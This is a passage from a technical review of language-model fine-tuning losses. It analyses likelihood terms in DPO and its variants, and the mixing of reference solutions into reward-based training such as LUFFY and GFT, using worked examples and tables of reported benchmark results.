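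Developers soon adopted the likelihood term. Llama 3 and TeleChat2 were trained with a coefficient of 0.2, and Selene Mini, a small model that judges other models' outputs, with a coefficient of 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* shows the term as a one-line setting in a standard training library, with a coefficient of 1 and β = 0.1.

These coefficients are hard to compare because the likelihood term has more than one definition. Pang and colleagues also used a coefficient of 1 with β = 0.1, but they divided the log-likelihood by the length of the output, while the formula in the *Guide* doesn't. For a solution of 200 tokens, dividing by length gives the likelihood term a weight of 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial weight of 0.05. Without the division, the weight is 1, which is 20 times DPO's. Copying the coefficient without checking the definition could therefore change the term's strength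 by a factor of 200.

### The likelihood term as a regulariser

Liu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the term in 2024. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, which is most likely on outputs that the data say little about. Their solution is to choose the policy that does best against the least favourable reward function consistent with the data:

max_π min_r { L(r) + η ( E_π[r] − E_ν[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) ) }

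Here L(r) is the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss. An imaginary adversary picks r to lower the policy's reward relative to a baseline distribution ν, but L(r) penalises it for contradicting the data. A larger η makes the adversary stronger.

If the maximum and minimum can trade places, we can solve for the policy first. For a given r, the best policy is the regularised optimum π_r, and the maximum of E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) is β log Z. Replacing r with β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, as in the derivation of DPO, makes the two copies of β log Z cancel. The remaining problem is to minimise

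DPO loss(π) − ηβ E_ν[ log π(y) ]

If ν is the distribution of preferred outputs in the dataset, the second part is the likelihood term, with the coefficient ηβ.

The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward belongs to the set the adversary chooses from. That set must be bounded and convex, so that the maximum and minimum can be exchanged, and the policy must be able to represent π_r for every reward in it. Under these assumptions, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the data cover well relative to the baseline. Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, so in practice the proof motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee how well a trained model will do.

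The proof also shows how the term handles an output missing from the data. If the example's dataset compares only A and B, the adversary can give C a low reward without fitting the data any worse. The policy therefore has to avoid C, whereas DPO alone moves almost all the probability to C. This is pessimistic, since the policy would avoid C even if C were excellent.

The coefficient in the proof gets smaller as the dataset grows, because more data leave less doubt about the reward. A fixed coefficient can do harm when labels are noisy. Suppose both outputs in each pair come from π_ref and people choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 0.5, these are the optimal probabilities of A:

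| α | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 (DPO alone, the same as π*) | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of preferred outputs alone | 0.27 |

The preferred outputs in this dataset are mostly C, because the reference model produces C so frequently that it is often paired with another C or preferred by chance. Imitating these outputs barely raises the probability from its starting value of 0.20. When answers are checked for correctness, every preferred output is correct, so the likelihood term and the contrastive term favour the same policy.

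### DPO-Positive

*Smaug* (2024) introduced a version of the term that switches on only when needed. Pal and colleagues found that displacement was worst in datasets where the two outputs differ by only a few edits. Their loss, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside DPO's sigmoid whenever the preferred output is less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ( βm − λ max(0, −β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w))) )

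While the penalty is active, the ratio w₊/w₋ stays at 1 + λ throughout training. This is because the penalty, unlike a separate likelihood term, is inside the sigmoid, so its weight shrinks in step with the contrastive weight.

DPO-Positive keeps the preferred output's probability from falling but doesn't make it rise. In the example, with β = 0.5 and λ = 1, a step along (0, 1) lowers A and activates the penalty, which pushes A back up to its starting probability and then switches off. A therefore stays close to 0.20 while B falls to zero and C rises to 0.80. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also makes the general objection that the loss can reach its minimum by eliminating the dispreferred output without making the preferred one more likely.

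*Smaug* reports more favourable results from the original experiments, in which the method outperformed DPO across a range of datasets, including ones whose paired outputs differ by many edits. The largest model trained this way, Smaug-72B, was the first open model to average more than 80% on a public leaderboard widely used at the time.

### Objections to a constant coefficient

Cho and colleagues' main objection to the ordinary likelihood term is that its weight, α, stays constant during training. The total weight on the preferred output is βσ(−βm) + α. The first part shrinks as the margin grows, so training gradually turns into supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs. They warn that the model may then overfit and drift away from the reference model. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, they calculate that the likelihood part is at least ten times as large as the first part from the start.

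The calculation is correct for a log-likelihood summed over the tokens. It doesn't apply to the loss that Pang and colleagues used, which divides the log-likelihood by the solution's length and so makes the likelihood term much weaker than the DPO term at first. The likelihood term's relative weight grows as DPO's sigmoid factor falls, and this may even be useful. For a 200-token solution, the two terms have equal weight when the sigmoid factor has fallen to 0.05. By then the model's implicit reward already separates the two solutions well, so a pull towards the correct one can do less harm.

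The evidence for overfitting is mostly theoretical. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for one pair whose outputs have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. The plots show too little effect at α = 0.01 and 0.1, good behaviour at α = 1 and a strong pull away from the reference model at α = 10. This is good evidence that the coefficient matters, but the best value for one pair of short outputs is weak evidence of the best value for long text.

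Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *LOOKALIKE* that the supervised loss and DPO can pull the parameters in different directions, which makes training on their sum less effective. In the example, the inner product of the contrastive and likelihood gradients is 0.85 − 1.45 = −0.6, which is also the change in log π(A) under the contrastive step. The inner product is therefore negative exactly when likelihood displacement occurs, so the two gradients conflict whenever the likelihood term is needed to stop the preferred output's probability from falling.

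### Alternating steps

Parikh and colleagues proposed alternating between the two losses instead of adding them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write plausible wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions, and to describe the student error behind a given wrong option. These are the results for their own dataset of pairs, in per cent:

| Added to DPO | Wrong options that match the original | Error descriptions judged correct |
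|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| DPO-Positive penalty | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Likelihood term in the same loss | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| Supervised and DPO batches in turn | 50.8 | 57.2 |
| Supervised and DPO epochs in turn | 51.6 | 56.6 |

With pairs built from the original human-written options instead, the joint likelihood term improved the first score from 47.7% to 49.1% but lowered the second from 54.0% to 52.4%. Alternating epochs improved both, to 51.4% and 57.0%.

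Alternation clearly helped on this task, but it's unlikely that it did so by removing the conflict. A small step on one loss followed by an equal step on the other changes the parameters by almost the same amount as one step on the sum. The strength of the supervised loss may matter more. Parikh and colleagues write its coefficient in the joint loss as λβ, as in the proof by Liu and colleagues. This coefficient is small for typical values of β unless λ is large, whereas alternating batches use the supervised loss at full strength. A joint loss with a coefficient of 1 would have been a fairer comparison.

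### Losses that limit the penalty

Other proposals weaken the push on the dispreferred output instead of strengthening the preferred one. Cho and colleagues' method, bounded DPO, replaces π(y_l) in the DPO loss with a mixture:

κ π(y_l) + (1 − κ) π_ref(y_l)

The mixture can't fall below (1 − κ) π_ref(y_l), so beyond a certain point the model can reduce the loss only by making the preferred output more likely. For a single pair, if the loss stays below its starting value, the preferred output keeps at least 1 − κ times its original probability. With κ = ½, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69, which is a tight limit for a long text. The limit isn't guaranteed for every pair in a large dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

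With ρ = π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l), we can compare the weights of several losses. The symbol s stands for each loss's own sigmoid factor, which starts at ½:

| Loss | Weight on the preferred output | Weight on the dispreferred output (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | βs | βs |
| DPO with a likelihood term | βs + α | βs |
| DPO-Positive, penalty active | (1 + λ)βs | βs |
| Bounded DPO | βs | βs · κρ/(κρ + 1 − κ) |
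| DDRO | 1 | ρ/(2 − ρ) |
| DIL-UKL | 1 | ρ |

At the start of training ρ is 1, so bounded DPO with κ = ½ gives the preferred output twice the weight of the dispreferred one. In the example, its first update points along (0.7, 0.4), the same direction as the sum of a contrastive update and an equally weighted likelihood update. The two methods differ later in training. As the dispreferred output becomes rare, bounded DPO's weight on it falls towards zero, and its weight on the preferred output shrinks with s.

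Bounded DPO doesn't avoid overfitting, though. Cho and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the optimum gives the preferred output a probability of 1 and the dispreferred one 0. They present this as an advantage over DPO, but it means the model memorises the preferred output, as it also does under DPO with a likelihood term if training continues indefinitely. Both methods need early stopping or enough prompts to make memorisation difficult.

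The last two rows come from Chen and colleagues' classification. DDRO and DIL-UKL estimate probability ratios and treat the two outputs separately. If the outputs come from π_ref, DIL-UKL has the same weights as TOPR without its cap on the ratio, and DDRO has the same weights as negative-aware fine-tuning with a success rate of one half. In both cases the weights agree at every policy, not just at the start, so the methods are equivalent in the strong sense, up to the scale of the reward.

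Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, propose another replacement, the bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss. They blame DPO's instability in mathematics on pairs that differ by only one or a few tokens. If the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, the model already strongly prefers the right answer, yet the difference in log-probability is only 2.8. (They give 1.2, which is the base-10 logarithm.) If the two tokens were equally likely under the reference model, DPO's sigmoid factor with β = 0.1 would still be above 0.4, so DPO would keep pushing down a token that is already unlikely.

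The BNF loss scores each output separately and needs neither pairs nor β. The gradient on a token's logit is largest when the token's probability equals its reference probability and shrinks as the probability moves away in either direction. For a bad output, this works much like TOPR's ratio applied to single tokens. But for a good output, the further a token's probability has fallen below its reference, the less the loss does to raise it. In the TOPR experiments, such weights could prevent recovery when good samples had little weight.

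Mao and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. BNF's advantage was in reasoning, where it lost less accuracy on four benchmarks. It roughly matched the best competing methods on two benchmarks of conversational question answering. On the hardest of the question-answering tests, it was rated 1186 and DPO 1181, a negligible difference.

### Rebalancing any loss

Chen and colleagues (2026) change the gradients but not the loss. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the weights on the two outputs during training so that w₊/w₋ is more likely to fall in the range where the preferred output's probability holds steady or rises and the dispreferred output's probability falls. This addresses the main weakness of a constant coefficient, since the right ratio differs between pairs and changes as the policy does. They report that the two log-probabilities separated more cleanly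 across losses and model sizes, and that benchmark scores improved in several settings. They also acknowledge that raising one probability while lowering the other isn't always best.

Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes MaPPO, a method that reweights the dispreferred output according to prior knowledge about the rewards. In one of his examples, the two outputs have rewards of 0.95 and 0.91, so both are good, yet DPO would try to suppress the second. MaPPO addresses this problem, but a likelihood term on the preferred output does not, because raising the better output doesn't stop the loss from pushing down the other. Lan reports consistent gains on three conversational benchmarks and no extra settings to tune.

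### Where the term is unnecessary or harmful

The case for the likelihood term is strongest in mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, where the preferred outputs are correct and probability that moves to an unjudged output will often go to a wrong one. In open-ended conversation, the preferred output is only better than one alternative, and many other answers may be just as good. Razin and colleagues think that displacement is often harmless here, since DPO has improved general instruction following despite it. Mao and colleagues, citing earlier comparisons by Meng and colleagues, say that methods with a likelihood term avoid collapse on mathematical data but do poorly on popular conversation and question-answering benchmarks. Those methods may differ from DPO in other ways, so this comparison isolates the term's effect less cleanly than the GSM8K test does.

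Better data can also make the term unnecessary. In the refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term stopped the fall in refusal rates, but plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised them further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models didn't cause displacement either. Filtering removes the cause of the problem and is practical when a developer can generate plenty of pairs. But it discards most of the data, and in mathematics the pairs that differ by one wrong step may be the most informative.

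The likelihood term is also redundant in losses that already constrain absolute probabilities, such as NCA. Adding it there trains the policy more strongly towards the dataset's preferred outputs, which helps only if those outputs are better than what the policy would otherwise produce.

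## Reference answers mixed into reward-based training

Many datasets have only one reference answer per prompt, such as a human translation or a worked solution, and no dispreferred outputs. A developer can train on these references alongside the model's own reward-scored samples. A reference helps most when every sample fails, because the model then has no good output of its own to learn from.

There are three ways to add a reference y*, and some methods combine them:

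- As a separate likelihood term, which adds λ∇log π(y*) to the policy gradient with a constant λ.
- As an extra member of the sampled set, where it affects the baseline and gets a weight as if the model had written it.
- As an off-policy sample whose weight depends on the current policy, for example on its success rate or on the probability of each token.

### What a reference adds

In the three-output example, A is the only correct output, so the policy gradient equals π(A)∇log π(A). The gradient of a likelihood term on A points in the same direction but has weight λ instead of π(A). If π(A) were 0.001 instead of 0.2, eight samples would include A less than 1% of the time. With λ = 1, the likelihood gradient would then be 1,000 times as large as the average policy gradient.

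The policy gradient and the likelihood term point in different directions when several outputs are correct. In the earlier example with two correct continuations, X and Y, and a wrong one, Z, the policy gradient changes their logits by +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. If X is the reference, the likelihood term changes them by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, so any λ above 0.2 lowers Y's logit, even though Y is correct and the model could already produce it.

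### The reference translation in a sampled set

Machine translation researchers faced this choice a decade ago. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, trained recurrent networks to maximise the expected BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. For each sentence, they built a set S from the reference and up to 100 different samples from the model. They then rescaled the probabilities within the set:

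Q(y) = π(y)^α / Σ_S π(y′)^α

With r̄ for the average reward under Q, the update is

α Σ_S Q(y) (r(y) − r̄) ∇log π(y)

The weights sum to zero, so this contrasts the outputs in S with one another. If α = 1 and S contains every possible output, it is the policy gradient.

The exponent α determines how much an unlikely reference counts. Suppose the reference is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than a typical sample, which is possible for a long sentence. With α = 0.1, its share Q is about 1/22,000 of the sample's share. With α = 0.005, it is 61% of the sample's share. Shen and colleagues found that α = 0.005 worked best, while 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically and 0.0001 was also worse than 0.005. Perhaps the reference needs a substantial share to be useful, but α also changes the relative shares of the samples. Every set in the experiments included the reference, so the results can't be used to separate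 these effects.

Minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points over likelihood training on five Chinese–English test sets. The gains were smaller for English–French (from 29.9 to 31.3) and English–German (from 16.5 to 18.0). Shen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the Chinese–English data had four references per sentence instead of one. Under likelihood training, BLEU peaked after about 20 hours and then fell sharply. Minimum risk training started from the best likelihood model, and its BLEU rose for about 30 hours, then kept improving slowly with slight oscillations.

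Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) found in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* that adding the reference to the candidate set could destabilise training. The model learned to give low probabilities to almost everything while scoring the reference slightly higher, which ruined the candidates it generated next. They therefore left the reference out and, for losses that needed a target, used the model's own candidate with the best BLEU score.

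This failure resembles likelihood displacement because the loss depends only on relative probabilities within the set. If the set contains only the reference A and a sampled B, with α = 1, the update in the three-output example is (0, 0.22). This update raises A's probability relative to B's, but it lowers log π(A) by 0.13 per unit step and raises log π(C). Drawing fresh samples limits this problem, because the update averaged over every output the policy might sample alongside A is (0.12, −0.10), close to the policy gradient.

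The two groups may have got different results because Edunov and colleagues generally used only 16 candidates per sentence, which gives a reference more influence than it has among 100. Neither group tested this explanation. (Reward-augmented maximum likelihood, which samples near the reference, avoids the problem because it has no negative weights.)

### Mixed losses in translation

Edunov and colleagues also tested two ways to keep the reference outside the set. One was a weighted sum,

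α · (token likelihood loss) + (1 − α) · (expected risk)

which they credit to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The other used only one loss per sentence. It applied the risk loss if the model already predicted the reference at least as well as a fixed baseline model, and the likelihood loss otherwise. The likelihood term thus switched on only when the reference became too unlikely, much as the penalty in DPO-Positive does.

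The sequence-level losses performed about equally well, and slightly better than beam search optimisation, a competing method. On a large English–French dataset, risk training reached 41.5 BLEU, comparable to the best systems of the time. Google's system made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based system it replaced. That figure measures the whole system, and the paper's summary of key findings doesn't mention the mixed loss, so the improvement isn't evidence for the loss itself.

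### A worked solution among the model's own

Reasoning models have revived the idea, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced LUFFY, which adds one correct solution written by DeepSeek-R1 to seven samples from the policy. They computed advantages over all eight, without dividing by the standard deviation. If m of the seven samples are correct, the group's mean reward is (m + 1)/8, and the given solution's advantage is

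1 − (m + 1)/8 = (7 − m)/8

The given solution's weight is 7/8 of the policy's observed failure rate, so it is 0.875 when all seven samples fail, 0.5 when three succeed, and zero when all succeed.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, use almost the same weight without the group. Their method samples two answers, finds the fraction p̂ that are correct, and updates the model only on the given solution:

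(1 − p̂) ∇log π(y*)

The samples determine the weight, but the model doesn't train on them. Wen and colleagues start from the part of the policy gradient that comes from correct samples. They then replace the probability of sampling a correct answer with 1 and the average correct answer with the reference answer. They acknowledge that this creates a new objective that is not mathematically equivalent to the original.

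For a single prompt, the factor 1 − p̂ changes only the size of the step. With small steps, the policy therefore follows the same path towards imitating the reference as in ordinary fine-tuning, only more slowly. When prompts share parameters, the method gives more influence to problems that the model can't yet solve. If training stops early, it also leaves more probability on alternative answers.

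Group fine-tuning (GFT) uses more outside solutions. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) combined one solution from the dataset, three from a larger model and four from the model being trained. They standardised the rewards across the group, as GRPO does. If all four outside solutions are correct and all four of the model's own are wrong, the outside solutions each get an advantage of 1 and the model's own each get −1.

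In GFT, a demonstration teaches the model something only if its group also contains a worse answer. An answer's advantage depends on how its reward differs from the group's mean, so the advantage is zero when the group contains a single demonstration or only correct ones. The GFT paper says that a group with a single demonstration reduces the method to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the model would learn nothing from such a group.

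Reference answers also make the baseline a biased estimate of the policy's success rate, p. If the reference answers are correct, the average baseline is (1 + 7p)/8 in LUFFY and (1 + p)/2 in GFT. With fresh samples, shifting the baseline by a constant affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. For example, when all seven LUFFY samples fail, each gets a weight of −0.125. If the policy almost never succeeds, these penalties contribute mostly noise, as in PMPO's all-wrong groups. In GFT, the reference answers also change the standard deviation, and therefore the relative influence of different prompts.

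### Solutions the model finds unlikely

A correct solution from another model may contain many tokens that the policy would almost never choose. LUFFY treats the solution as an off-policy sample with importance weights. The proper weight for a token is π/π_teacher, but Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, which lets them use existing solutions without computing it. The update for a token with probability π is then

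A · π ∇log π

where A is the solution's advantage. This is dynamic fine-tuning multiplied by the advantage, and it has the same weakness of almost ignoring unlikely tokens. Yan and colleagues observed that the model reinforced the parts of the solutions it already found likely and neglected the unfamiliar ones. They therefore replaced π in the objective with π/(π + γ), where γ = 0.1, which changes the update to

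A · γπ/(π + γ)² · ∇log π

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which reproduced LUFFY as a baseline, also chose γ = 0.1 after trying 0.01 and 0.2.

GFT uses a threshold instead. Its update for a token is A · π ∇log π if π is below τ and A · ∇log π otherwise, and τ ≈ 0.7 gave the best results. The table compares the weights on ∇log π for a solution with an advantage of 1:

| Token probability | Likelihood | Importance weight alone | LUFFY | GFT, τ = 0.7 |
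|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |

LUFFY puts the most weight on tokens with a probability of about 0.1, which are unfamiliar but not implausible. Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning uses the weights in the likelihood column, multiplied by 1 − p̂, so on an unsolved problem it gives even a very unlikely token full weight.

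All these weights apply to single tokens. If LUFFY used the probability of the whole solution, the update would almost vanish, as it did in dynamic fine-tuning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the small chance of sampling the reference cancels the implied weight of 1/π, so the gradient on a token's logit never exceeds 1. Gan and colleagues instead argue that this weight makes gradients explode on unlikely tokens, and they use that argument to justify their threshold. The gradient formula printed for GFT also contains an extra factor of 1/π that doesn't follow from its loss. This factor would give unlikely tokens their full weight again, so the table uses the loss instead of the printed formula.

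GFT's weights are also useful on wrong answers, where they shrink the penalty on a token once it becomes unlikely, much as TOPR does.

### Entropy, volatility and collapse

Researchers usually measure exploration by entropy, which is near zero when the policy almost always writes the same thing. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell much faster with the importance weight alone than in training on the policy's own samples. With LUFFY's modified weights, entropy stayed above the on-policy level throughout, while the on-policy run's entropy came close to zero after about 200 steps. Some of this extra entropy could come from learning a second writing style, so it doesn't by itself show that the model explored more useful solutions.

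A more direct test trained Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard problems. With on-policy training, the reward collapsed to zero because the model rarely found a correct answer. With LUFFY, it rose steadily. Both methods worked on easier problems. This is good evidence that a provided solution can supply the training signal that the model's own attempts lack. In the main LUFFY experiment, however, the training reward dipped at first as the model adapted to the longer solutions, and only later overtook the on-policy run's reward.

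Removing GFT's token threshold made accuracy fluctuate severely during training, and removing its group comparison slowed learning. Gan and colleagues also found that KL divergence from the starting model was highest for supervised fine-tuning and much lower for GFT and GRPO.

The GFT paper presents the method's scores with 128 and 256 answers as evidence that its outputs are more diverse, but this is doubtful. The average score fell slightly between 128 and 256 answers for all four models compared, although more attempts can't reduce the chance that at least one is correct. The untrained model's scores also nearly match its single-answer accuracy, so the scores are probably averages over many answers and therefore weak evidence about diversity.

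Wen and colleagues report that GRPO collapsed but give no comparable measurements for their own method. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which they used for their own method, GRPO's reward fell towards zero at all three model sizes. At 10⁻⁶, training was stable at first, though some runs deteriorated late. They argue that self-weighting is stable because its squared gradients are smaller on average than those of supervised fine-tuning. They are smaller because self-weighting multiplies the same gradient by a number between 0 and 1, and a lower learning rate would also shrink the steps.

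The convergence proofs for LUFFY and Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning don't cover the methods as used. LUFFY's proof requires a positive lower limit on the importance weights, but a token's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. The proof also leaves out the modified weights. Wen and colleagues' proof for Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning holds for at most S² steps, where S is the number of steps between updates of p̂. Their algorithm updates p̂ with every batch, so the proof covers very little of a real run.

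Pure imitation also affects how much reinforcement learning can improve a model afterwards. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that during ordinary likelihood training on long mathematical solutions, entropy dropped sharply after each pass through the data. It fell more smoothly when the method stopped training on tokens whose probability had already risen by 28% relative to a recent copy of the policy. Reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics score from 47.0% to 53.3% after the limited training and from 48.0% to 52.4% after ordinary training.

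### Accuracy

Yan and colleagues compared several ways to use the same kind of DeepSeek-R1 solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are average scores in per cent on six mathematics tests and three tests of other subjects:

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples | 45.5 | 57.3 |
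| The same with a separate likelihood term | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Adding a separate likelihood term to the reward-based loss did worse than using either alone. It also took 73% more computing time than LUFFY. Yan and colleagues attribute this to very long outputs that copy the style of the solutions. The result is evidence against a constant imitation term, but LUFFY also uses a different baseline and different token weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect. The strength of the likelihood term probably also matters, as it does in DPO.

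LUFFY's token weights seem to account for its lasting advantage. With the importance weight alone, accuracy rose quickly at first but ended level with on-policy training. LUFFY beat on-policy training by 4.6 points in mathematics but only 0.5 in other subjects. The 6.2-point gain in the paper's abstract is over an earlier model trained on different data.

In the GFT experiments, the most informative result comes from varying the mix of outside solutions and the model's own samples. Each group had eight answers, the model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the scores are averages over three mathematics tests:

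| Outside solutions | Own samples | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 24.8 |
| 6 | 2 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 45.6 |
| 0 | 8 | 30.8 |

The formula predicts the low score with only outside solutions, because such a group has no contrast. The score with only the model's own samples suggests that many groups lacked a correct answer. Two outside solutions were enough to fix this, and adding more didn't help.

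With equal numbers of each, GFT scored 70.5% on MATH, compared with 66.0% for GRPO and 60.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Removing the threshold lowered GFT's score to 66.0%, and removing the group comparison lowered it to 63.9%. With DeepSeekMath-7B, however, supervised fine-tuning scored higher on MATH than GFT (46.5% against 44.8%). With Llama-3.2-3B, GFT did better without the larger model's solutions (51.7% against 49.6%), perhaps because their style differed too much from Llama's own.

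Wen and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics problems. These are single-answer accuracies in per cent:

| Model and test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-weighted | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, MATH-500 | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 0.6B, GPQA Diamond | 14.1 | 15.7 | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| 1.7B, MATH-500 | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 1.7B, GPQA Diamond | 25.8 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 28.8 |
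| 4B, MATH-500 | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |
| 4B, GPQA Diamond | 10.1 | 27.3 | 32.3 | 30.3 |

Self-weighting matched or beat supervised fine-tuning throughout. GRPO did better than self-weighting at the two smaller model sizes, but it used eight samples per problem while self-weighting used two. With two samples, GRPO still scored higher than self-weighting on both tests with the smallest model. However, on two harder competitions, it solved none of the problems in 16 attempts, while self-weighting solved two or three of the 30 in each.

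Random weights did worse than self-weighting with the same average weight on all four tests of the smallest model, so the benefit doesn't come merely from smaller updates. The difference was only two or three problems on each competition. The weights are also less accurate than they look, because a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counts as a success and reduces training on a problem the model can't solve.
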